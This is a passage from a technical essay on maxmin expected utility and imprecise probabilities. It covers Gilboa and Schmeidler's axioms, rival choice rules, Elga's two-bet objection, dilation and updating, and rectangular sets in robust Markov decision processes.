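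The agent in their theorem has preferences over acts. An act gives a lottery with known probabilities in each state of the world. For example, a bet on red gives $100 for certain if the ball is red and nothing if it is black. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. An even mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a 50% chance of what each act gives there.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
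|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive | Being undecided |
| Certainty independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, keeps their order | Caution that varies with the stakes |
| Continuity | If f beats g and g beats h, some mixture of f and h beats g and some other mixture loses to it | Infinitely good or bad acts |
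| Monotonicity | An act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | Preferring an act that is better in no state |
| Uncertainty aversion | If two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good | A taste for imprecision |
| Non-degeneracy | The agent prefers some act to some other | Indifference to everything |

The unusual axioms are certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, which replace the independence axiom of expected utility theory. That axiom covers mixtures with any act, not just constant acts, and it conflicts with Ellsberg's choices. Suppose an agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. Mixing each bet half and half with the bet on black turns the red bet into an even mixture of the two bets and leaves the black bet unchanged. Full independence requires the agent to be indifferent between the mixture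 and the black bet. But the mixture gives an even chance of winning whichever colour is drawn, just like a bet on the known urn, which most of Ellsberg's subjects preferred to a bet on the unknown urn.

The two bets hedge each other, and full independence rules out a preference for hedging. Certainty independence allows one because it applies only to mixtures with a constant act, which pays the same in every state and so cannot hedge anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture these mixtures more easily than mixtures with other acts, which makes them less likely to reverse their preferences.

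The weaker axiom, certainty independence, still excludes some tempting behaviour. If a bet on red is worth 0.4 to the agent, then a one-in-ten chance of holding that bet must be worth 0.04. An agent violates the axiom if it ignores imprecision when little is at stake and so values that chance at 0.05.

Uncertainty aversion determines whether imprecision counts for or against an option. An agent that valued a bet on either colour at 0.6 could satisfy certainty independence, but it would violate uncertainty aversion, because it would value an even mixture of the two bets at only 0.5. Uncertainty aversion is persuasive only if mixing the bets is a real hedge. In this framework the lottery is drawn after the state is settled, as in the version of the game where nature commits before the draw.

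With two states, a set of distributions and a minimum follow almost at once. Write (x, y) for an act with utility x if the ball is red and y if it is black, and suppose the agent values both (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 0.4. If x is at least y, the act amounts to a sure y plus x − y units of the bet on red. Certainty independence lets sure amounts and changes of scale carry straight through to the value, so

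V(x, y) = y + 0.4(x − y) = 0.4x + 0.6y.

If y is larger, the same steps give 0.6x + 0.4y. The first formula is the expected utility when red has probability 0.4, and the second when it has probability 0.6. In each case the value is the lower of the two, so V is the lowest expected utility as the probability of red runs from 0.4 to 0.6. This interval isn't assumed in the axioms but comes from the values of two bets. If each bet were worth 0.6, the same steps would give the highest expected utility over the interval, but uncertainty aversion rules this out.

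The general proof takes the same route. Among constant acts, certainty independence is just the usual independence axiom, so von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function u. By continuity, every act f is exactly as good as some constant act, and V(f) is the utility of that constant act. Uncertainty aversion then makes V concave, meaning that the value of a mixture is never below the corresponding average of values. A concave function lies on or below its tangent planes. Here the slopes of each plane are nonnegative, by monotonicity, and add up to 1, by certainty independence, so they form a probability distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler find these distributions with a separating hyperplane, the device behind the minimax theorem, and collect them in a closed convex set C:

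V(f) = min_{p ∈ C} E_p[u(f)].

Conversely, every agent that maximises such a minimum satisfies the axioms other than non-degeneracy, which is needed only to make C unique. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published the result in 1989, read C either as the agent's own beliefs or as the possible distributions in a statistical problem. On the statistical reading, the axioms lead to Wald's minimax rule, which Wald had called reasonable when the prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

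### Information and attitude

In this theorem, the set C comes from the agent's choices alone. In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) object that nothing in the theorem supports the usual reading of C as the set of distributions that the agent's information allows, because the model doesn't include that information. They add it by having the agent rank pairs (P, f), where f is an act and P is a set of distributions that the agent has been told contains the true one. The agent can then compare the same bet under different information, as Ellsberg's subjects did when they chose between urns.

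The agent still maximises a minimum, but over a selected part of P. Under some further axioms, it selects this part by shrinking P towards a central distribution s, which for an interval is the midpoint. The value of the pair is then

ε min_{p ∈ P} E_p[u(f)] + (1 − ε) E_s[u(f)],

where ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures aversion to imprecision. At ε = 0 the agent maximises expected utility under s, and at ε = 1 it takes the worst case over everything it was told might be true. Ellsberg had already suggested a formula of this kind.

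Two people can value a bet on either colour from an urn of 100 balls at 0.4 for different reasons. One knows that between 40 and 60 of the balls are red and has ε = 1. The other knows nothing about the mix and has ε = 0.2, so values the bet at 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem assigns both of them the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. But for a new urn with between 20 and 80 red balls, the first values a bet on red at 0.2 and the second at 0.44.

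Gajdos and colleagues also show that for one agent to be more averse to imprecision than another, the first agent's selected set must contain the second's. This comparison does not depend on either agent's utility function, so it separates aversion to imprecision from ordinary risk aversion.

In the six-gamble example, the chance of heads h lies between 0.28 and 0.70, so the midpoint is 0.49. Gamble 3 is worth 2.49 − 0.21ε, which is more than the sure 2.35 of gamble 5 whenever ε is below 2/3. An agent can therefore accept all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms without considering every distribution that its information allows.

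### Walley's buying prices

The requirement that the agent can compare any two acts is more disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being undecided between two options from being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent, any small improvement to one option breaks the tie, but an undecided agent may stay undecided. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that agents are sometimes obliged to be undecided, because a complete ranking would go further than the evidence supports.

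Walley arrived at the lower expectation without requiring the agent to have a complete ranking of gambles. In his interpretation, which Troffaes describes, a gamble's lower expectation is the highest price the agent would pay for it (strictly, the supremum of such prices). An event's lower probability is likewise the highest price the agent would pay for a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs.

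Suppose the agent has priced only one kind of ticket, which pays 1 on heads. It will buy these tickets for up to 0.28 each and sell them for 0.70 or more. Gamble 3 pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, the same as a sure 2 plus one ticket, so the agent should pay up to 2.28 for it. Gamble 2 pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, the same as a sure 4 minus four tickets. The agent wants at least 2.80 for four tickets, so it should pay up to 1.20 for this gamble.

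To value any other gamble, the agent can find the most valuable package of sure amounts and already priced tickets that never pays more than the gamble. The value of this package equals the gamble's lowest expected value over all distributions that fit the agent's prices. The minimum therefore follows from prices the agent has already accepted, and the agent need not fear that h is 0.28.

Some lists of prices are inconsistent. If an agent would pay 0.6 for a ticket on heads and 0.5 for a ticket on tails, it would spend 1.10 on a pair that always pays 1, a certain loss of 0.10. No probability distribution fits these prices, so the credal set is empty. An agent that offers at most 2.10 for gamble 3 while valuing a ticket on heads at 0.28 makes a milder mistake. It faces no certain loss, but it has missed what its own prices imply.

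Walley's reading is not enough to justify the maximin rule, however. A buying price compares a gamble with keeping one's money. To choose between gambles 3 and 5, the agent should ask what it would pay to swap one for the other. Swapping gamble 5 for gamble 3 changes its expected payoff by h − 0.35, which could be between −0.07 and 0.35. The opposite swap could change it by between −0.35 and 0.07. The agent would not pay for either swap, so its prices do not determine which gamble to choose, whereas the maximin rule picks gamble 5 because its worst expected payoff is 2.35, compared with 2.28 for gamble 3.

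### Other rules for the same set

Maximality is the choice rule that fits these swap prices. It permits an option unless some rival has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the credal set. E-admissibility, which I. J. Good and Levi proposed, permits an option only if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare both with the maximin rule and note that all three reduce to maximising expected utility if the set contains only one distribution.

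Among the alternative rules, interval dominance rejects an option only if its highest expectation is below the lowest expectation of some rival. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, ranks options by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expectations. It becomes the maximin rule if all the weight is on the lowest, and the maximax rule if all of it is on the highest. Minimax regret, which Savage suggested, is based on how far each option's expectation falls short of the best available under each distribution. It picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

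| Rule | Gambles it permits |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 5 |
| Maximax | 2 |
| Hurwicz, with weight w on the lowest expectation | 2 if w < 1/7, 3 if 1/7 < w < 5/6, 5 if w > 5/6 |
| Minimax regret | 5 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

The Hurwicz rule can violate uncertainty aversion. Suppose an urn holds red, black and yellow balls in wholly unknown proportions. A bet on red has expectations from 0 to 1, so with weight w on the worst case it is worth 1 − w, and so is a bet on black. An even mixture of the two has expectations from 0 to 1/2 and is worth (1 − w)/2, which is less than either bet for every w below 1. Someone who thinks the best case deserves some weight will see this as a reason to doubt the axiom.

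Minimax regret does not give one fixed ranking of the gambles. With all six available, the largest shortfall is 0.53 for gamble 5 and 0.60 for gamble 3, both at h = 0.28, where gamble 2 would have earned 2.88. Without gamble 2, the largest shortfalls are 0.45 for gamble 5 and 0.10 for gamble 3. The agent therefore switches from gamble 5 to gamble 3 when it loses an option it was not going to choose. Its preference between two acts depends on what else is available, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework does not allow.

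Gamble 5 is maximal but not E-admissible. It is maximal because it beats gambles 1 and 3 at h = 0.30 and gamble 2 at h = 0.50, and maximality allows a different value of h for each one-to-one comparison. E-admissibility requires a single value of h at which gamble 5 is the best option, and the search for the least favourable distribution showed that there is none.

Allowing the agent to randomise removes this conflict. The lottery over gambles 2 and 3 that has an expected payoff of 2.4 at every h beats gamble 5's sure 2.35, so gamble 5 is no longer maximal or a maximin choice. The lottery is E-admissible because it is a best response to h = 0.4, the least favourable chance. The agent's lottery at any saddle point is E-admissible for the same reason.

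Maximality and E-admissibility also coincide once the agent can use lotteries. If an option x is not E-admissible, then for each distribution in the credal set some rival beats x, though the rival may differ between distributions. The minimax theorem, applied to a game whose payoff is the rival's expected advantage over x, then gives a single lottery over the rivals that beats x under every distribution, so x is not maximal either. Schervish and colleagues show that the equivalence can fail if the set of distributions is convex but not closed, which is another reason to require closure. The equivalence also depends on nature committing before the lottery is drawn.

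The rules still differ in how much they leave to the agent. Troffaes favours E-admissibility and maximality on the ground that they permit fewer options as the credal set shrinks, whereas the maximin rule usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. But an agent who follows E-admissibility or maximality often needs something else to reach a decision. For example, E-admissibility permits Ellsberg's choices but does not require them, since a bet on the unknown urn is also best under some distributions. Levi lets the agent break such ties by considering how secure each option is. In *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007), Steele examines whether this second step is as harmless as Levi thought. In the six-gamble example, Levi's tie-break would select gamble 3, which has the highest lower expectation of the three E-admissible gambles and also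 the highest minimum payoff.

Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* collects formal properties that distinguish such rules. Seidenfeld, who has compared maximin and E-admissibility in detail, framed much of the dispute in 1988 as a choice between giving up independence and giving up a complete ordering. Maximin keeps the ordering, and E-admissibility gives it up. It is hard to see what would settle the dispute for a single decision, but Troffaes reports that Seidenfeld's case against maximin comes from sequences of decisions.

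### Elga's two bets

Sequences of decisions also raise an objection to imprecise credences themselves. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines an agent who cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally. The agent's probability for some proposition H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent is offered two bets in quick succession, knows in advance that both will be offered, and will not change its mind about H in between. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

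| Bets accepted | If H is true | If H is false | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A maximin agent that considers each bet on its own refuses both, because each has a negative lower expectation. It gets nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed it $5. An agent with a single probability h for H always accepts at least one bet, because it accepts A if h is below 0.6 and B if h is above 0.4. Elga argues that any perfectly rational agent must accept at least one of the bets and that no plausible rule for imprecise credences requires this. He concludes that perfect rationality requires precise credences.

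Elga originally included Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that allow the agent to refuse both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he withdrew the charge against maximin, crediting the correction to Seidenfeld and to an article by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. His mistake was to assume that the agent does not look ahead. If the agent has accepted A, it will accept B too, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst expected result of −$5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B, whose worst expected result is −$7.50, because refusing leaves it with $0. The agent can foresee this when it decides about A, so it accepts A and then B to get the $5.

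Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that this works for every interval. If the lowest probability of H is above 2/5, an agent that refuses A will accept B. If it is 2/5 or less, the lowest expectation from refusing A is at most 0 and the lowest from accepting A is at least 5, so the agent accepts A. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own credences, is sure they will not change, remembers what it did, and expects to choose rationally later. These conditions are demanding, but Elga's description of the case already includes some of them, and he gives no argument for a principle that would hold without them.

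Looking ahead does not help the permissive rules in the same way. E-admissibility will permit the agent to accept or refuse B whatever it did about A, so the agent may not know in advance which it will do. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely. At h = 0.8, refusing A then has an expected payoff of 5, half of the 10 that B alone would earn, while accepting A has an expected payoff of 0, the average of 5 for both bets and −5 for A alone. Refusing A is therefore permissible, because it is best at h = 0.8. Refusing B afterwards is also permissible, because it is best at h = 0.1, so the agent may refuse both bets. Chandler uses an argument of this kind against E-admissibility, and it extends to maximality and interval dominance because they permit everything that E-admissibility permits. An agent that could commit to a whole plan would never choose to refuse both, but Elga's agent cannot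 commit to a plan in advance.

Levi accepted this consequence. According to Elga, Levi saw no obligation to use the same distribution in two different decisions and thought that requiring this would make judgement too rigid over time. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also argues that Elga assumes too much about rational sequences of choices.

Rinard offers another solution in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015). She treats the credal set as philosophers often treat vague words. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every distribution in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible under none. If it is permissible under some but not others, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. For Elga's agent, it is indeterminate whether refusing A is permissible and whether refusing B is. But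 no distribution in the set permits refusing both, so refusing both is determinately impermissible.

This gives the verdict Elga wanted without making the agent's credences precise, though someone offered only bet A gets no definite answer. Karge (2021) reports a further objection from Bradley, that some accounts of this type solve Elga's problem but give up a central reason for having imprecise credences. Karge proposes a modified version to meet this objection.

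Elga's bets therefore count against E-admissibility and maximality more than against a maximin agent that can predict its own choices. Maximin has a different problem with sequences of choices, because it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Elga mentions this problem in his correction and credits it to Seidenfeld.

### How large should the set be?

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow C to be any closed convex set, from a single distribution to the set of all distributions. They are equally compatible with a range of 0.28 to 0.70 for the coin and a range of 0.1 to 0.9, although the highest price for gamble 3 is 2.28 with the first and 2.10 with the second. Someone who finds maximin too cautious may therefore be objecting to a particular set and not to the rule.

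Gajdos and colleagues answer part of the question. If an experimenter states the possible contents of an urn, that statement fixes P, and the agent's aversion to imprecision determines how much of P the agent uses. But they don't explain where such information comes from, and outside a laboratory usually nobody states P.

One of Elga's examples shows how hard it can be to set the limits of an interval of probabilities. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga lets the probability that the next object is toothpaste be an interval from 0.1 to 0.8, and considers a rule that values every bet at the midpoint. A ticket that pays $100 if the object is toothpaste would then be worth exactly $45. He thinks this defeats the purpose of imprecise credences, because evidence too vague to fix a probability should not fix an exact price either.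 A similar complaint applies to maximin. Under that rule, the most an agent should pay for the ticket is exactly $10, and nothing about the bag explains why it should be $10 rather than $9 or $12.

Kosoy favours the rule because an agent can learn to do well by its standard, a reason that does not depend on these axioms. The axioms concern preferences at a single moment, so they do not determine how the set should change when the agent observes something, or whether the agent will then still want to carry out its earlier plan.

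## Does new evidence upset a worst-case plan?

A maximin agent can work out the best plan for everything it might observe, then make one of those observations and prefer to depart from the plan. An agent that has a single distribution and updates it by conditioning never has this problem. Whether an agent with a credal set has it depends on the shape of the set and on when nature chooses.

The usual way to update a credal set is to condition every distribution in it. When the agent observes an event E, it replaces each member p by

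p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E),

and drops any member that gave E a probability of zero. The new lower and upper probabilities of A are the extremes of these conditional probabilities. With Walley's priors for a coin, this update narrows the interval for heads. But conditioning can also make an interval wider.

### Dilation

Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, retell a simple example of Walley's. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The two might always match, for instance, or always differ. Let θ be the probability that they match, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is

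θ/2 + (1 − θ)/2 = 1/2

for every θ. If the first toss lands heads, this probability becomes θ, and if it lands tails, it becomes 1 − θ. In both cases the agent's interval widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. This widening is known as dilation, and here the agent can be sure that it will happen before it sees anything.

The philosopher Roger White thinks that dilation counts against imprecise credences. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent knows nothing about some proposition X. White writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the coin so that nobody can tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with "X" facing up. This means the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so a member of the credal set that gave X a probability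 of x now gives heads the same probability. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads. If "not-X" had landed facing up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

White objects that the agent knows all this in advance. According to the reflection principle, a person's credence now should match what they expect it to be later. If the agent's credence in heads will be the interval from 0 to 1 whatever the agent sees, it seems the credence should already be that interval, even though the coin is fair and the credence should therefore be 1/2.

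Part of the answer is that the two later states of belief are different, although they give heads the same interval. A member with x = 0.9 moves to 0.9 if "X" lands facing up and to 0.1 if "not-X" does. The two outcomes are equally likely, so its expected later credence is 0.5, and every other member satisfies reflection in the same way. The agent's original beliefs were also partly imprecise, because the probability that the coin lands heads with "X" facing up is x/2, which could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dilation extends this imprecision to the agent's credence in heads.

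This is a reasonable defence of dilation as an account of belief, but it doesn't help with decisions. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single distribution never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. Dilation undermines this result, and the result fails outright for a maximin agent.

### Guessing Y after seeing X

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study an agent that sees X and then has to guess Y, where each variable is 0 or 1. The agent knows only that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, so its credal set contains every joint distribution of X and Y that gives Y = 1 this probability. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the agent wants the lowest worst-case probability of error.

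Before seeing X, the agent can choose a plan that assigns a guess to each value of X. Guessing 1 regardless of X has an error probability of 1/3 under every distribution in the set. No plan can guarantee less, because the set contains a distribution under which X and Y are independent. Seeing X doesn't help predict Y under that distribution, so every plan is wrong at least a third of the time.

Now suppose the agent sees X = 0 and conditions every member of the set. Let r be the probability of Y = 1 given X = 0. One member of the set gives the pair X = 0, Y = 0 a probability of 0.1 and the pair X = 0, Y = 1 a probability of zero, so r is 0. Another does the reverse, so r is 1. Mixtures give everything in between. If the agent guesses 1 with probability λ, its error probability is

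λ(1 − r) + (1 − λ)r,

which is at worst the larger of λ and 1 − λ. The agent keeps this as low as possible by setting λ = 1/2, so it tosses a fair coin and is wrong half the time. The same reasoning applies if it sees X = 1.

| Way of guessing | Worst-case error before seeing X | Worst-case error after seeing X |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always guess 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Guess the value of X | 1 | 1 |
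| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agent can foresee this, so if it expects to update by conditioning and then follow the maximin rule, it should be willing to give up as much as 1/6 of the loss from a wrong guess to avoid being shown X. Looking ahead kept a maximin agent from refusing both of Elga's bets, but here it only leads the agent to avoid the evidence.

What goes wrong is that the agent protects itself against two worst cases that cannot both be true. Let w be the probability of X = 0, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of Y = 1 after X = 0 and after X = 1. Every member of the set satisfies

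w r₀ + (1 − w) r₁ = 2/3.

After seeing X = 0, the agent worries that r₀ might be 0, and after seeing X = 1, it worries that r₁ might be 0. Either could be 0, but if both were, Y could never be 1. The agent judges an advance plan against only one distribution at a time, and any distribution that makes "guess 1" bad after one value of X makes it good after the other.

Conditioning also discards the fact that made the plan work. If the agent had known that Y = 1 had probability 0.99 instead of 2/3, its conditioned set would still allow every probability from 0 to 1, and it would still toss a coin. An agent that keeps only the conditioned set cannot recover the original number, so it has no way of seeing that it should stick to its plan. (The infra-Bayesian update keeps some additional information and continues to guess 1.)

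### Two games with different opponents

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the agent has switched games. They call the opponent a bookie, but it plays the role of nature in the game against a credal set. In the first game, nature picks a distribution from the set, chance determines X according to that distribution, and both players see the result. The agent then acts, and chance determines Y. In the second, both players see X before nature picks a distribution. Nature may pick any member of the set that gave the observed value positive probability.

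| | Nature picks before X is drawn | Nature picks after seeing X |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's equilibrium rule | The best advance plan | Condition every member, then apply maximin |
| In the guessing example | Guess 1 | Toss a fair coin |
| Worst-case error | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Grünwald and Halpern prove that each game has an equilibrium, or saddle point, and that the agent's equilibrium strategy is always a rule of the kind in the table. An agent in the first game should therefore keep to its advance plan after seeing X. In the second game, the agent should plan from the outset to toss a coin. Neither game involves any inconsistency. The agent in the example looks inconsistent because it planned for the first opponent and then played against the second.

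This also explains how free evidence can leave the agent worse off. In the second game, nature also sees X and may be able to use it better than the agent can. If the credal set contains only one distribution, the two games are the same and conditioning is right in both.

In most applications, nobody sees X and then decides how Y depends on it. A patient's illness, for example, does not change because a doctor reads a test result. The first game describes such cases better, and the agent has a good reason to keep to its plan. An agent that uses nature only to express caution may still prefer the second game, but in the guessing example this raises its guaranteed error.

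Guessing 1 regardless of X ignores the evidence, and Grünwald and Halpern give a general condition under which some best advance plan does this. The condition is that, for any probabilities for Y that the credal set allows, the set contains a distribution with those probabilities under which X and Y are independent. Nature can then choose the probabilities for Y that are worst for an agent who sees nothing, and make X independent of Y. Seeing X doesn't help against that choice, so the agent cannot guarantee more than it could without X.

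In the guessing example, the least favourable distribution is one of those in which X and Y are independent. Conditioning it on X leaves the probability of Y = 1 at 2/3, so guessing 1 is the best response. More generally, when the set of distributions is convex, the best advance plan is always a best response to conditioning one particular member of the set. As in the choice between gambles, that member depends on the agent's losses, so it cannot serve as the agent's belief.

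In other problems, the agent should neither ignore the evidence nor condition the whole set on it. Grünwald and Halpern use the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the other doors, and the contestant doesn't know how he chooses between them. Always switching wins with probability 2/3 however the host chooses, so it is the best plan, and it remains the best if the penalty for switching is small enough.

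Suppose the host opens door 2. Let h be the probability that he does this when the car is behind door 1. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then

h / (1 + h),

which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. At 1/2, switching has no advantage to make up for its cost. A contestant who conditions every distribution and guards against this case switches only about half the time. One who ignores the host's choice sees three equally likely doors and stays with door 1 to avoid the cost. Neither follows the best plan.

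### Calibration

Another test of an update rule is whether its forecasts are calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days for which they forecast a 10% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Grünwald and Halpern extend this idea to sets of probabilities by grouping together all the observations after which a rule reports the same set for Y. The rule is calibrated if, for each group, that set is exactly what the original credal set implies for Y given that one of the group's observations occurred.

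Conditioning fails this test in the guessing example. It gives the interval from 0 to 1 whether X = 0 or X = 1, so the two observations belong in the same group. Since one of them always occurs, the probability of Y = 1 given that group is the overall probability, exactly 2/3. A rule that ignores X gives 2/3 in both cases and is calibrated.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose the agent knows that Y always equals X but knows nothing about the probability of either value. If she ignores X, she assigns each value of Y the interval from 0 to 1, which is calibrated but useless, since X reveals Y. Grünwald and Halpern therefore also require sharpness, meaning that no other calibrated rule gives smaller sets. They prove that when the credal set is convex, every sharply calibrated rule sorts the possible observations into groups and conditions on the group that contains the actual observation.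 Ignoring the evidence means putting all the observations in one group, and ordinary conditioning puts each in its own group.

Which grouping is sharp depends on the credal set. Sharp calibration also doesn't guarantee the best advance plan. In the version of Monty Hall with a cost for switching, the best plan is to switch every time, but neither of the two ways to group the host's two possible actions leads the contestant to do so. Convexity made no difference to lower expectations, but it matters for calibration because a mixture of two distributions in the set may give Y a probability that neither of them does.

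### Rectangular sets

Another way to avoid the conflict is to restrict the credal set. A joint distribution of X and Y consists of the probabilities of the values of X and, for each value, the conditional probabilities of Y. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of X from one member, the conditional probabilities after X = 0 from a second, and those after X = 1 from a third. Nature's earlier choice then does not restrict its later ones.

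The best advance plan then agrees with what the agent wants after conditioning. Let K be the credal set, K|x the set after conditioning on X = x, and f the payoffs of a plan. If K is rectangular and every member gives each value of X a positive probability, then

min_{p ∈ K} E_p[f] = min_m Σ_x m(x) min_{q ∈ K|x} E_q[f],

where m runs over the probabilities for X that members of K allow. The left side can never be smaller than the right, because each p has an expectation that is an average of its conditional expectations, and none of these is below the corresponding minimum. To make the two sides equal, nature needs to put together the worst m and the worst q for each x. In a rectangular set, the resulting distribution is a member.

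The right side of the equation takes the worst case separately for each observation. So when the equation holds, a plan whose lower expectation is higher than another's after every observation also has the higher lower expectation in advance. The equation fails in the guessing example because nature cannot set both r₀ and r₁ to 0 and keep the probability of Y = 1 at 2/3.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, extend this to any finite number of steps and prove a converse. They consider an agent whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point where it might have to choose. Under some further conditions on how it values outcomes over time, this agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its credal set is rectangular and it updates by conditioning every member. Dynamic consistency here covers the whole ranking of plans, not just the best one.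 Grünwald and Halpern show that for a single observation and a particular choice, the best plan may remain best after conditioning even if the set is not rectangular. They also find that conditioning is sharply calibrated whenever the set is convex and rectangular.

An agent whose set is not rectangular can make it rectangular by adding all the missing combinations. Epstein and Schneider show that this produces the smallest rectangular set containing the original, and that it leaves beliefs about the next step unchanged at every point. It can greatly change beliefs about anything further ahead. In the guessing example, the enlarged set contains every joint distribution of X and Y, so the agent plans from the start to toss a coin. The agent is now consistent, but only because it has given up the one thing it knew.

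### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers and operations researchers use rectangular sets to plan over many steps. Their standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent is in one of a finite number of states, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and wants the highest reward it can guarantee over that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy and nature picks the transition probabilities.

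Suppose each state s and action a has its own credal set K(s,a) for the next state, and nature's choice for one pair does not restrict its choice for any other. Garud Iyengar, and Arnab Nilim with Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that the agent can then solve the problem one step at a time. Let v(s) be the highest discounted total reward that it can guarantee from state s. The robust Bellman equation is

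v(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ K(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where r(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ after action a. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for known transition probabilities.

To solve the equation, the agent starts with any guess at v, substitutes it into the right side to get a new guess, and repeats. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the guesses computed from them differ by at most γd, because averages, minima and maxima cannot increase the largest difference. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the guesses converge to it, as *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) sets out. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce the error to about half a percent of its original size. Each round can take a lot of computation, since the agent has to solve a minimisation for every state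 and action.

A weaker assumption is that nature chooses independently for different states, but may have to choose jointly for the actions within a state. The agent might then need a lottery over actions to get the best guarantee, as it did with Troffaes's gambles. In the equation above, nature can choose separately for each action, so a lottery doesn't improve the guarantee.

Without either assumption, planning becomes much harder. Grand-Clément proves that even calculating the worst-case reward of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In the proof, nature tries to keep the agent away from the only rewarding state for as long as possible, which amounts to searching a network for a route that visits every point exactly once. An earlier paper, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024), showed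 that in general only rectangular models can be solved by an equation of this kind. When such an equation does work for another set, there is a rectangular set that gives each policy the same worst-case value as that set does.

The difficulty arises when the same unknown quantity affects more than one state. One of Grand-Clément's examples comes down to the following choice. A fair coin sends the agent to room A or room B, and an unknown p lies between 0 and 1. In room A, the agent's best action earns 1 − p. In room B, it can take 0 or accept a gamble with an expected payoff of 2p − 1. An agent that finds itself in room B should refuse the gamble, which could lose 1. But suppose that before the coin toss it plans to accept the gamble half the time. Its expected payoff is then

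(1/2)(1 − p) + (1/4)(2p − 1) = 1/4

for every p, whereas a plan to refuse guarantees nothing, since p could be 1. The gamble in room B hedges what the agent would have earned in room A. Once the agent is in room B, the hedge no longer looks worthwhile. Rectangularity removes this conflict by letting nature use a different p in each room.

Whether the agent can learn also depends on when nature moves. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one of which always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. Nature decides which is which at the start and cannot change it. After each press, the agent collects any reward and returns to the buttons. If the agent presses a button at random the first time and then always uses the one it knows is good, it guarantees about 4.29 in total with γ = 0.9. Any policy that ignores the past guarantees at most 2.37.

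If nature could swap the buttons before every press, the first press would teach the agent nothing useful, and 2.37 would be the most it could guarantee. The same is true if nature chooses once but may also choose a machine whose buttons each work half the time. Adding mixtures to the set did not change the value of a single gamble, but with repeated presses it matters whether nature settles the mixture once or the machine tosses a new coin at every press. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same general point, that one unknown model fixed at the outset need not pose the same problem as a set of possibilities at every transition.

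### What rectangularity costs

A two-step example shows how much an agent can lose by treating nature's choices as independent when they aren't. Suppose the agent has to survive two stages and receives 1 if it does. One stage has a failure probability of 0.1 and the other 0.3, but the agent does not know which comes first. Its probability of survival is

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

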